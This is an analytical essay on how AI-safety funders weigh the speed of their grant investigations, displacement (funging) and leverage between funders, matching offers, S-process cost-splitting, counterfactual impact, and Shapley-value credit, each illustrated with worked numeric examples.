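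Quick approval of a $10 million grant can still be right if staff are already confident, which in this example means putting the chance of a serious flaw below 2%. Delay can also do harm, since a founder may lose potential recruits while waiting. Coefficient Giving removed steps especially for grants clearly above its bar, where more work would seldom change the decision. But staff have to judge that a grant is clearly above the bar before fully investigating it, and because of the optimiser's curse, some of the proposals that look best at that stage will be overrated.

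The calculation also assumes that a flawed grant only wastes the money. If the grant would do as much harm as the money could have done good, finding the flaw is worth twice as much. Grants that might speed up AI development or damage a whole area's reputation therefore deserve slower decisions than their size alone would suggest.

Removing one of two approvers can matter even if the remaining one is very good. If each independently notices half of all flaws, a quarter of flaws get past both, while half get past a single approver. Colleagues who share the same assumptions will miss many of the same flaws, so removing one of them lets fewer additional flaws through.

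Investigators with less time are also likely to rely more on reputation. A Fields Medal is strong evidence that Tsimerman can judge and attract mathematicians, but weaker evidence that he can run an institute. An unknown founder with an equally good plan would probably need more than 12 days to convince investigators.

Coefficient Giving could measure what it loses by investigating grants faster. It could pick 20 of its quick approvals at random, have someone else spend 50 hours investigating each, and count how many decisions would have changed. This would take 1,000 hours, a little over half of one grantmaker's working year.

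## Funging: how one funder's grant changes another's

The benefit of a grant depends on both the project and who else would have paid for it. If a second funder was ready to pay and the grant arrives first, the second funder spends its money elsewhere. Grantmakers call this displacement funging, from "fungible", which describes things that can replace one another. Part of the grant's benefit then comes from whatever the second funder pays for instead.

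### What a dollar is worth when others might pay

Suppose a donor is considering a project that yields *v* points per $1,000, and there is a probability *p* that a foundation would otherwise cover the same costs. If the foundation would have stayed away, the donation adds *v*. If it would have paid, the project ends up with no more money than before, and the foundation's money goes to its marginal grant, which yields *m*. The expected value of the donation per $1,000 is:

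(1 − *p*) × *v* + *p* × *m*

If the project yields 3, the foundation's marginal grant yields 1, and there is a 60% chance that the foundation would have paid for the project, this comes to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.8. The formula can also be written as *v* − *p* × (*v* − *m*), so the loss depends on both the chance of displacing the foundation's money and how much less its marginal grant yields than the project. The table gives the value of $1,000 donated to this project.

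| Yield of the foundation's marginal grant | 20% chance it would have paid | 60% chance | 100% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

In the bottom row, the donor loses little even if the foundation was certain to pay. In the middle row, whether the foundation would have paid can change the donor's decision. If the donor's best alternative yields 2 and would otherwise go unfunded, the project is the better choice only if *p* is below 50%.

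The donor has to judge *m* by their own values. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, so the money a donor displaces might leave AI safety. For a donor who cares only about AI safety, *m* would then be close to zero, however good the other grant is. If the foundation saves the displaced money, *m* is the value of whatever that money eventually funds, so it again depends on the value of the foundation's last dollar.

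Displacement can also be partial. If a $100,000 donation leads the foundation to cut its own grant by $60,000, the donation is again worth 1.8 per $1,000. If the project can use both grants, the foundation may still pay its full amount.

Leverage is the opposite effect, in which a grant draws other funders' money towards a project. One formula covers both:

*v* + *k* × (*v* − *m*)

Here *k* is the change in other funders' spending on the project for each dollar the donor gives. In the first example, *k* is −0.6. If each dollar instead attracts another 50 cents, *k* is 0.5 and the donation is worth 3 + 0.5 × 2, or 4. A small early grant can attract money this way by giving a new group enough of a track record for a larger funder to assess it.

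A fundraiser who counts the extra 50 cents at its full value, and so claims 4.5, is right only if the other funders' money would otherwise have achieved nothing. If that money would have gone to something equally good, the leverage is worth nothing, and if it would have gone to something better, the leverage does harm. When *m* is 5, attracting the extra 50 cents reduces the donation's value from 3 to 2.

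### The giver's dilemma

Funders who understand funging have a reason to let someone else pay. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to give, they have a reason to give nothing, so each gains by hiding their intentions and waiting.

For example, suppose the charity needs $1 million and can't use more. Alice and Bob have $1 million each, and both think the charity yields 3 points per $1,000. Each has a different second choice, which yields 2 points per $1,000 by their own estimate but only 1 by the other's.

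| What happens | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays, Bob waits | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Bob pays, Alice waits | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Both pay the full amount | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Both wait and the charity gets nothing | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| They split the cost | 4,500 | 4,500 |

GiveWell's ideal was for both funders to be honest and pay half each. Splitting the cost produces the same total value, 9,000, as letting one of them pay, but neither funder loses by telling the truth, so the two bad outcomes are less likely.

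In a comment on the post, Michelle Hutchinson pointed out that the problem depends on Alice and Bob distrusting each other's judgement. If they agreed on the second-best option, it wouldn't matter who paid for the best one. She suggested that they first pool what they know and look for a second choice they agree on. AI safety funders often disagree about which research is useful, so they can face this problem even when they all want to prevent the same catastrophe.

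GiveWell faced a real case of this that year. A donor had privately said they would give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity that GiveWell recommended. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million in total, while the donor would have supported a total of up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the donor's planned gift, it would have recommended that others give SCI $1 million less, and SCI would still have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would have received $7.3 million.

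GiveWell set the target halfway between the two totals, at $6.8 million, which the donor accepted. In the formula, *k* was −0.5, because half of the donor's money displaced other giving. Another commenter, David Barry, preferred to weight the totals by how much money each side was moving, which gave about $6.5 million. The donor might then have regretted speaking up, because giving $1 million would have added only a little over $200,000 to SCI's income.

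### Fixed shares, caps and announcements

A foundation can negotiate with another donor, but not with thousands of small ones. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three ways for Good Ventures to handle this. Good Ventures could wait until February, see what individuals had given, and fill whatever gaps remained. This would fund every charity fully at the lowest cost to Good Ventures, but an individual's gift would only save Good Ventures money. It could match donations, which would reward individuals for giving but let them determine how much Good Ventures gave and to whom. Or it could commit to a fair share of each gap and pay that amount whatever others did.

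GiveWell chose the last approach, except for the gaps it considered essential. It recommended that Good Ventures pay for all of those, which came to $24.9 million. Including that $24.9 million, Good Ventures would cover half of all the gaps that were good enough for it and suitable for individual donors. The recommended total was about $44.4 million, so all those gaps together must have come to about $89 million.

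An example shows why the best gaps deserve different treatment. A charity has a $10 million gap, and small donors could cover half of it. If a foundation pays for everything, the donors' $5 million will go to work that yields only 0.5, compared with 1 for the foundation's own marginal grant. If the foundation pays only half, it saves $5 million for that marginal grant but risks leaving part of the gap unfilled.

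| Yield of the charity | Total value if the foundation pays for everything | Total value if it pays half and small donors pay the rest | Amount small donors must give for paying half to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32,500 | 35,000 | More than $4m |
| 1.5 | 17,500 | 20,000 | More than $2.5m |

The foundation has to be confident that small donors will supply at least 80% of their half for the better charity, but only 50% of their half for the weaker one.

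In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected that splitting treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything to deserve it. He also questioned what a fair share means when Good Ventures is so much larger than the other donors. The second objection is hard to answer, and GiveWell admitted that it picked 50% partly because the figure didn't look like a response to individuals' likely giving. The arrangement lasted a year. From 2016, Good Ventures' budget for GiveWell's charities didn't depend on the size of their funding gaps.

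A funder can also cap its share of a grantee's income, which creates different incentives from paying a fixed share. The next table compares three funders' approaches to a project that needs $1 million. One fills any gap, another always pays $500,000, and a third fills the gap but won't supply more than half of the project's income.

| Outside donations | Gap-filler pays | Fixed-share funder pays | Capped funder pays |
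|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| $400,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| $600,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |

Each outside dollar adds exactly a dollar to the project with the fixed-share funder and nothing with the gap-filler. The capped funder in effect matches outside donations until they reach $500,000, and after that each outside dollar displaces one of its own. The cap therefore gives the project a strong reason to look for other donors. But a donor can't tell whether a gift will bring leverage or funging without knowing how much others have given. The cap is also risky for a project with few potential supporters. With only $200,000 from outside, this project would get $400,000 in total, less than half of what it needs.

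Funders can announce their plans in advance under any of these rules. Good Ventures finalised its 2014 grants before most individuals gave, so a later gift would normally raise the charity's income by the full amount. GiveWell also decided against frequent updates on donations, since each update would encourage donors to offset each other's gifts. It would post an update only when a charity seemed sure to raise as much money as it could use well.

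A funder's announcement changes donors' behaviour only if they believe it. If a foundation says it will pay half but then covers every project's shortfall, donors will learn to wait for it to do so. Even a funder that keeps its word may give less next year to a charity that did well this year, though GiveWell considered this link indirect and rough. AI safety has so few large funders that they can often discuss a grant directly, and GiveWell thought such conversations could usually produce a split that both sides found fair. Small donors aren't part of those conversations, so they still depend on public commitments.

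### Open Philanthropy's two-for-one match

In August 2023, Open Philanthropy began a two-for-one match for the Long-Term Future Fund, offering up to $3.5 million over six months. The match replaced direct grants because both organisations wanted the fund to become more independent.

A donor who gave $1 put $3 into the fund, but Open Philanthropy then had $2 less for its other grants. If *v* is the yield of the fund's marginal grant and *m* is that of Open Philanthropy's, the donor's dollar was worth:

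3*v* − 2*m*

This is the leverage formula with *k* equal to 2. The result depends on how the two marginal grants compare.

| Open Philanthropy's marginal grant compared with the fund's | Value of a matched dollar compared with an unmatched one |
|---|---|
| Worthless | 3 times |
| Half as good | 2 times |
| 90% as good | 1.2 times |
| Equally good | The same |
| 50% better | Zero |

The Long-Term Future Fund told donors that the match made their gifts one to three times as valuable (the first and fourth rows), depending on how much they valued Open Philanthropy's marginal dollar. Most of the fund's supporters shared Open Philanthropy's broad aims, and Open Philanthropy said the money would otherwise probably have gone to other longtermist grants. For these supporters, a multiple between one and two is more plausible than three. The range also assumes that Open Philanthropy's marginal grant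 was no better than the fund's. The match offer is some evidence for this, but Open Philanthropy was also paying to make the fund more independent, so it might have accepted slightly worse grants.

The calculation changes if the match money would have reached the fund anyway. If the probability of this is *a*, the donor's dollar is worth:

*v* + 2 × (1 − *a*) × (*v* − *m*)

If *v* is 3 and *m* is 1, a dollar is worth 7 when the match depends entirely on the donor, 5 when there is an even chance that the matching money would have come anyway, and 3, the value of the donor's own dollar, when the matching money was certain to come.

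The fund might have received the match money anyway, either because Open Philanthropy decided to support it directly if donors gave too little, or because other donors used up the match. The second possibility became more likely as the months passed. At the start, the fund expected donations of about $120,000 a month, which would have drawn only $1.44 million of the $3.5 million available. But fund manager Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), reported that it had raised about $1.1 million by 13 September, or $3.3 million with the match. Another $650,000 in donations would use up the rest of the match.

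Donors reached the limit by 21 December, more than a month before the deadline. In hindsight, someone who gave in September probably brought the fund little extra from Open Philanthropy, because later donors would have claimed the same money. But a donor in August couldn't have known this, and some later donors may have given only because they saw the campaign succeeding.

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community, had a match on the same terms. In December, its managers still didn't expect to reach the matching limit, so a gift to that fund was more likely to bring in additional matching money. Whether this did more good depended on the quality of the fund's grants.

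The founder of Lightcone Commons tells evaluators to give matching offers no special treatment and to consider them as ordinary evidence about a grant's cost-effectiveness (*Lightcone Commons*, Habryka, 2026). A commenter welcomed this because many matches don't really depend on the donor, and added that it would be odd for Coefficient Giving to match money that Moskovitz gives through Lightcone. Much of the money on both sides could come from Moskovitz.

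### How the S-process splits a bill

The S-process lets funders settle these questions before anyone pays. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), each evaluator draws a curve for every application they assess, showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. The software then cycles through the evaluators, spending a little of each one's budget on whatever that evaluator values most at that point. If an evaluator values project Alpha's first dollar at 10 and Beta's at 7, their money goes to Alpha until the next dollar to Alpha is worth only 7, and then to both.

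Funders draw similar curves to determine how much of their money each evaluator controls. Everyone can see the simulated results, discuss them and revise their curves before the round ends. The S-process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund's averaged scores favoured grants that managers agreed on. A colleague who strongly disagrees with a recommendation can publicly disown it but can't block it.

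Lightcone Commons uses the same basic process. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets in the round, up to the amount they both want to give. The funder who wants to give more pays the rest alone.

Suppose one funder has $10 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger funder pays $66,667 and the smaller pays $33,333. The smaller funder also pays the remaining $50,000, bringing its total to $83,333. The table shows what happens if either funder misstates its preference.

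| Larger funder's stated limit | Smaller funder's stated limit | Larger funder pays | Smaller funder pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (honest) | $150,000 (honest) | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| $50,000 | $150,000 (honest) | $33,333 | $116,667 | $150,000 |
| $0 | $150,000 (honest) | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| $100,000 (honest) | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

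The larger funder gains by falsely claiming to have no interest in the project. The project still receives $150,000, and the larger funder has another $66,667 to spend. The smaller funder has $66,667 less for its other grants, so the larger funder would gain nothing if it valued those grants as much as its own. If it values its own marginal grants at 1 point per $1,000 and the smaller funder's at 0.5, it gains about 33 points.

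The same lie has a drawback for the smaller funder, because the project loses $50,000 that only this funder wanted it to have. Suppose the smaller funder values that $50,000 at an average of 1.5 points per $1,000, its own marginal grant at 1 and the larger funder's at 0.5. The lie saves it $83,333, worth about 83 points. But it loses 75 points at the project and about 17 because the larger funder has $33,333 less to spend elsewhere, which leaves it about 8 points worse off. If it could secretly give the project $50,000 after the round, the lie would leave it better off, because the project would receive the full $150,000 and the smaller funder would still spend $33,333 less.

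The larger funder could also understate its budget. If it entered only $5 million and spent the rest elsewhere, its share of the first $100,000 would fall from $66,667 to $50,000. This would be harder to notice, because funders may join with any amount. Tallinn and Moskovitz were tentatively listed at $10 million and about $5 million in the first round, the same budgets as in this example. With those budgets, Moskovitz would pay half as much as Tallinn towards a project they both wanted, although he gives away far more in total.

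Habryka's safeguards make such tactics less attractive. Evaluators rank projects as if each evaluator were the only funder in the round, so nobody should leave out a good project because a colleague will fund it. By default, all funders and evaluators can see these rankings. If one funder changes its plan near the end, the others can change theirs too, and the round closes only when everyone approves the result. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars any who don't from all future rounds.

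Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in four Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds and in Lightcone's first, thinks people can take part honestly and get good results. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he says they can game the process somewhat, but not without others noticing. This is plausible when a funder suddenly loses interest in a project it praised, but less convincing when a funder keeps quiet from the start, since others can't easily tell whether its lack of interest is real.

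Inaccurate curves may be a larger problem than dishonest ones. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected evaluators to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. Zvi spent considerably longer, and wrote that the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. The software can divide a grant's cost among funders to the dollar, but the result is only as accurate as the curves. Lightcone lets evaluators skip applications outside their expertise, which should leave more time for the others.

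### Early grants and conditional money

Large rounds are slow, so both funders let trusted people make grants before a round ends. This causes deliberate funging between the early grant and the later one. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, calls these early grants speculation grants. In the second round of 2023, the fund deducted each one from the amount the S-process later recommended. If the early grant was larger than the recommendation, it replaced the recommendation.

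AI Impacts, a research group, received a $72,000 speculation grant and a later recommendation of $179,000 from Tallinn. The early grant counted toward the recommendation, so it gave AI Impacts money sooner without raising Tallinn's total above $179,000. The Future of Life Institute, another funder in the round, separately gave AI Impacts $162,000. The Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, received $70,000 early but a recommendation of only $4,000, so the early decision added $66,000. Across the round, speculation grants and one direct grant by Tallinn added $2.51 million beyond what the process recommended.

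The Survival and Flourishing Fund also coordinated with Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn mostly funded. Many organisations had applied to both. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and the fund then chose a target total for each organisation and counted Lightspeed's grant towards it. Otherwise, Tallinn might have paid for the same work twice.

Lightcone Commons reimburses grantors for early grants to projects that later receive enough funding. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it at least that much, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. The project gets its money sooner, and the grantor can use the same money again. A grantor with $100,000 who recovers 70% of it each round could eventually make about $333,000 of early grants. The grantor's budget shrinks mainly through grants to projects that later evaluators reject, although funders can partly reimburse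 grants to projects that were almost funded.

This arrangement gives grantors a reason to predict what other evaluators will like. A grantor who backs an unpopular project loses the money, but the early grant also makes the most difference in that case, because the project would otherwise have received nothing. Habryka encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose projects later look highly effective. But if the same evaluators decide which projects look effective, a grantor with unusual but correct opinions could still run out of money.

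Tallinn's $10 million for the first round was conditional on other funders supplying another $10 million. The tentative list had about $14.3 million from others, including $5 million from Moskovitz, about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and at least $5 million from two anonymous donors. Without Moskovitz, the others would have fallen about $700,000 short. Losing any other single donor on the list would not have caused a shortfall.

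A condition like this gives leverage only to the donors whose gifts bring the total up to the threshold, whereas the Open Philanthropy match offered $2 for each dollar up to its limit. Someone who added $100,000 to the tentative list would have had no reason to count any of Tallinn's money as an effect of their gift. Even Moskovitz's leverage may have been worth little, because if Tallinn would otherwise have given the $10 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the gain is only the difference between what the two processes would have funded.

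Lightcone planned to announce its first recommendations by 23 October 2026, but it does not appear to have published the results. A list of grants would show which projects received money, but not how much funging the process prevented. To estimate that, Lightcone would need to ask funders before the round what they would fund without it, then compare their answers with the final allocation.

### Where the largest funder will not pay

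Funging is weaker in areas that the largest funder has ruled out. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several smaller areas of work, which it did not list. These areas together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one field it supported. It also no longer planned to expand into new causes. According to the announcement, Good Ventures made this decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and it didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

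The areas reportedly included wild animal welfare and farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. Open Philanthropy staff had also wanted to explore whether digital minds could have moral status, but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund that work. Moskovitz said each additional area used up energy, attention and political influence, which he considered more limited than his money. A grant can therefore use up more than money and investigators' time, though this may not be true for a donor with fewer public commitments.

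Such a withdrawal changes *p* for other donors. A project in an abandoned area might yield 2.5, compared with 3 for the project in the first example. If nobody else would fund it, a donation achieves the full 2.5. The better project has a 60% chance of getting money from a foundation anyway, so a donation to it is worth only 1.8, and the donor should choose the weaker project. Open Philanthropy similarly expected its tighter limits to leave stronger opportunities for others.

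How a donor should interpret a refusal depends on the reason for it. If Good Ventures won't consider a whole area because its leaders lack time for it, the refusal is little evidence about any particular project. If investigators studied a project and rejected it as poor value, *p* may be just as low, but the donor should also lower their estimate of *v*.

One funder's withdrawal doesn't bring *p* to zero either. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' work on insect welfare through 2026, so a donor to that work might now displace the Navigation Fund's money. Longview has a fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare. Several small donors may also try to fill the same well-known gap at once.

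Good Ventures can change its mind too. By October 2025 it was again willing to consider, case by case, work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. A donor who started funding work on digital minds in 2024 because Good Ventures had ruled it out should therefore re-estimate *p* before renewing a grant.

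## Whether a grant changes what happens

Even if no other funder would pay for a project, the applicant might still do it without the grant, by living on savings or working at weekends, or might take a job that does just as much good. To estimate counterfactual impact, an investigator therefore has to predict what the applicant would do if refused.

A grant can create a project, start it sooner, make it larger or change its direction. Suppose a team wants to build tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. With the grant, it would produce 20 points of value a year for the five years before such tests become obsolete, or 100 in total. How much of that value the grant adds depends on what the team would do without the money.

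| What the grant changes | What happens without it | Value without it | Added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the project exists | The team does nothing useful | 0 | 100 |
| When it starts | The team starts a year later | 80 | 20 |
| How large it is | The team has half the staff | 65 | 35 |
| What it works on | The team builds less useful tests | 70 | 30 |

Small first grants fit the top row best. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all, and applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safer job. Other grants mainly save time. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal, who now works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, quotes a former grantee who says they would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but that a career grant and a fellowship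 made them useful much sooner.

### The applicant's alternative

Suppose someone asks for a $20,000 stipend to do research worth 100 points. They will do it with probability 0.9 if they get the grant and 0.5 if they don't. If they don't do the research, they will take a job worth 30 points. The grant adds:

(0.9 − 0.5) × (100 − 30) = 28

The person's work has an expected value of 93 with the grant and 65 without it, so the grant adds 28. Crediting the grant with the full 100 points would overstate its effect more than threefold, because the research might happen anyway and the job has some value. The next table varies the probability that the research happens without the grant and the value of the job, and keeps the probability with the grant at 0.9.

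| Chance of the research without the grant | Job worth 0 | Job worth 30 | Job worth 70 | Job worth 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 56 | 24 | −16 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 28 | 12 | −8 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 3 | −2 |

In the last column the grant does harm, because it draws the person away from something better.

The most impressive applicants tend to have the best alternatives. For example, an applicant might do research worth 200 points or take a job worth 150. If a grant raises the chance that they do the research from 85% to 95%, it adds only 5 points, which is 10% of the 50-point difference. A funder that ranked applicants purely by talent would still choose this grant over one that adds 28 points by funding someone less talented.

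### What investigators can find out

The applicant's other funding applications are the easiest thing to check. An applicant waiting to hear from two other funders, each with an independent 40% chance of saying yes, has a 64% chance of getting money from at least one. The investigator can ask for the funders' names, the amounts requested and the decision dates, then contact the funders with the applicant's permission.

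An organisation's reserves help show how soon a refusal would matter. A group with $600,000 that spends $50,000 a month can carry on for a year, so it doesn't need a grant today to stay open next month. The grant may still let the group hire someone now, in which case the investigator should value that hire and not the whole organisation.

A funder can also ask what a smaller grant would change. Suppose an applicant would do work worth 20 points in the evenings with no grant, 70 with $30,000 and 100 with $60,000. The full grant adds 80 points, or 1.33 per $1,000, which is above a bar of 1.2. But the second $30,000 adds only 30 points, or 1 per $1,000, so the funder should offer only $30,000. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from alumni. This suggests that most people would have taken part without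 the extra $10 an hour. But someone who needs to leave a full-time job may be unable to do so on half a salary.

The job an applicant would take without the grant is harder to learn about. An investigator can ask whether the applicant has a job offer, when it expires, and what they did after earlier rejections. Their past behavior is usually better evidence than what they say they would do now.

The last list of borderline applications from the Long-Term Future Fund contains several clues about whether a grant would change what happens, although the fund fictionalised the details. A legal expert wanted $25,000 to finish a book on AI governance for a university press, and other funders had paid for earlier sections. The book would probably have appeared eventually, so the grant would mainly have brought it forward. A doctoral student who wanted $40,000 for work on biotechnology security already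 had part of the money. The $6,000 grant would have paid for weekend work, so it wouldn't have taken time from the applicant's working week, but they might have done some of the project unpaid.

### Why applicants overstate their need

Applicants are more likely to be funded if investigators believe they have no alternative. Open Philanthropy told applicants in *Career development and transition funding* (2022) that the programme was less likely to fund someone who could secure equivalent support elsewhere. The policy saves money for people who need it, but it also gives applicants a reason to say they have no other options. It can also discourage them from applying to other funders, since they might lose the first offer if they receive a second.

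Some applicants have an incentive to understate their need for a grant, because a founder who says "I'll do this whatever happens" sounds committed, and one with other backers looks like a safer choice. Honest applicants may also misjudge how long they would continue without money. These errors don't reliably cancel out, so an investigator should give more weight to bank balances, job offers and decision dates than to general statements of need.

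A funder can also promise money that it pays only if the applicant turns out to need it, such as a stipend that lapses if their PhD funding comes through. A commenter on Bergal's post proposed something similar for people who are afraid to leave a good job to start a training programme. If they tried, failed and couldn't find another decent job, the funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. This could cost up to $300,000 a person, but the commenter expected most people to find work within a few months. The promise might change someone's decision at very little cost, though it would also weaken their reason to look for a job quickly.

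### What grantees say afterwards

The most direct survey of this question comes from outside AI safety. Fast Grants funded Covid-19 research early in the pandemic and later asked recipients how much the money had accelerated their work. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that, of the 80 who answered, 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant and 32% said it had sped them up by a few months. If nobody gave both answers, only 4% gave a different one.

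Recipients had a reason to overstate how much the funder had helped, and none of them could know what would have happened without the grant. But there is some evidence of what other funders did. Yale's School of Public Health hadn't provided timely money for a saliva test that became very successful, although the university had an endowment of more than $30 billion. By May 2020, the National Institutes of Health had funded none of the many Covid-19 proposals from the University of California, Berkeley. This supports the claim that the grants saved time, but it is weaker support for the 64% figure, because some of those projects might have found money a year later.

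MATS asked scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they would have done instead. 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they might have done it with one. 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% might have taken classes. People could choose several answers, so between 24% and 37% named independent alignment research. The programme may have improved or accelerated these scholars' research, but it probably didn't bring them into the field.

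In late 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a survey about where they worked and how the programme had helped. They cited better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Skills were the most common single answer, but MATS concluded that connections and validation mattered more, which is true only if the other three answers are counted together. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treated the results as an upper bound on its impact.

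In 2023, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds programmes that bring people into the field, ran a larger survey. The team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours at 20%. Respondents had no list to choose from, so they probably weren't naming these influences just to be polite.

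But the team chose people who were already in the field or close to it. The sample left out anyone who attended a university group and then became, for example, a dentist. It also had no comparison set of similar people who never had such a group. An influence can also be important without being necessary. A student might name the reading group that introduced them to AI safety even if they would have found the subject online a year later.

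All these surveys leave out rejected applicants. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, whose author runs a small grants programme, suggested asking them whether they had made progress anyway, but they may be hard to reach. When GiveWell surveyed organisations about its investigations in 2025, five of the 22 contacts whose investigations hadn't led to a grant replied, compared with 75 of the other 100. Public records such as published papers and staff pages could fill some of the gaps.

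The best comparison would be between applicants just above and just below the bar, who should otherwise be similar. Suppose a fund checks 50 people on each side a year later and finds that 80% of those it funded did the project, compared with 45% of those it rejected. The estimated effect is 35 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. That is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what would have happened without the grant. It also measures the effect on marginal applicants, which a funder most needs to know, though it provides little evidence about outstanding ones. The Long-Term Future Fund had the scores to make this comparison for hundreds of applications but does not appear to have published one.

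Expert judgement is another option. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked participants to estimate how many times more valuable one grant had turned out to be than another, counting only what each grant changed, and to give a range, such as 1 to 10 times. The method lets people compare grants without a unit of value. But a participant who thinks a project was excellent but would have happened anyway could give the same answer as one who thinks it was mediocre but wouldn't have happened without the grant. Asking separately how good the project was and whether it would have happened anyway would reveal the disagreement.

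### When several funders claim the same result

Coefficient Giving's survey let each of its 329 respondents name four influences on their career. If every influence were credited with the whole career, the total would come to as many as 1,316 careers. The impact of grants can be overcounted in the same way, even if everyone calculates counterfactual impact correctly.

Suppose two funders support a project worth 100 points. If the project needs both, it fails when either withdraws, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 and the two impacts add up to 200. If either funder alone would have been enough, the project continues unchanged when one withdraws, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the project is still worth 100.

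The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides the credit so that it adds up to the total. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, records how much value each adds on arrival, and averages the result over every possible order:

Shapley value of *i* = average of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the group that arrived before contributor *i*, and *v* is the value a group can achieve without anyone else.

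| | Project needs both funders | Either funder is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Added by whichever arrives first | 0 | 100 |
| Added by whichever arrives second | 100 | 0 |
| Counterfactual impact of each | 100 | 0 |
| Total of the counterfactual impacts | 200 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 50 | 50 |

Sempere (2019) argued that donors should use Shapley values instead of counterfactual impact. Under this method, contributors who play the same part get the same credit, and nobody gains credit by waiting for others to go first. It also corrects misleading cost estimates. If saving a life takes four organisations that each spend $5,000, each can claim to save a life for $5,000, but saving another would cost $20,000.

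Sempere's main argument is that donors who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can reach a worse result together. He borrowed an example from Rohin Shah in which two donors have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each can claim an impact of 15. If they fund Q and R instead, each can claim only 10, but the total value is 20 rather than 15. Shapley values favour funding Q and R, because they credit each donor with 10 for that plan and 7.5 for P.

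The example is a weaker objection to counterfactual reasoning than it looks. The table gives the total value of each pair of choices, assuming P achieves nothing with half its money.

| | Second donor chooses P | Second donor chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| First donor chooses P | 15 | 10 |
| First donor chooses Q | 10 | 20 |

A donor who expects the other to choose R does more good by choosing Q. P is the better choice only if the other donor has a more than two-thirds chance of picking it. The two can get stuck on P if each expects the other to choose it, but talking would solve this, because they could compare the total of 20 from Q and R with the 15 from P without dividing the credit.

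If the second donor has already paid for half of P and can't get the money back, the first should pay for the other half. That adds 15, compared with 10 for Q. A donor who compared a Shapley share of 7.5 with 10 would choose Q and do less good. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar objection to the older idea that people should judge an act by their share of what a group achieves.

Defenders of the Shapley value reply that this misapplies it. Once the other donor's choice is fixed, only one contributor is left to consider, so the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact, as Sempere noted for any case with a single agent. This is a good answer, but it implies that counterfactual impact is the right measure for an investigator deciding on one grant while everyone else's plans are settled.

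The researcher would produce 65 points without the stipend and 93 with it. The funder alone would produce nothing, so its Shapley value is 14, half of the 28 points the stipend adds. If the bar is 1 point per $1,000, the $20,000 stipend has to add 20 points, so the funder should pay. A funder that compared 14 with the bar would refuse and lose the 8 points by which the stipend clears it. The funder could restate the bar in Shapley values too, but then grants with many contributors would rank lower even if they changed just as much.

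The answer also depends on how one counts the contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's cost is 40 cents per vaccination. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the cost is $2.20, even though the charity has done the same thing.

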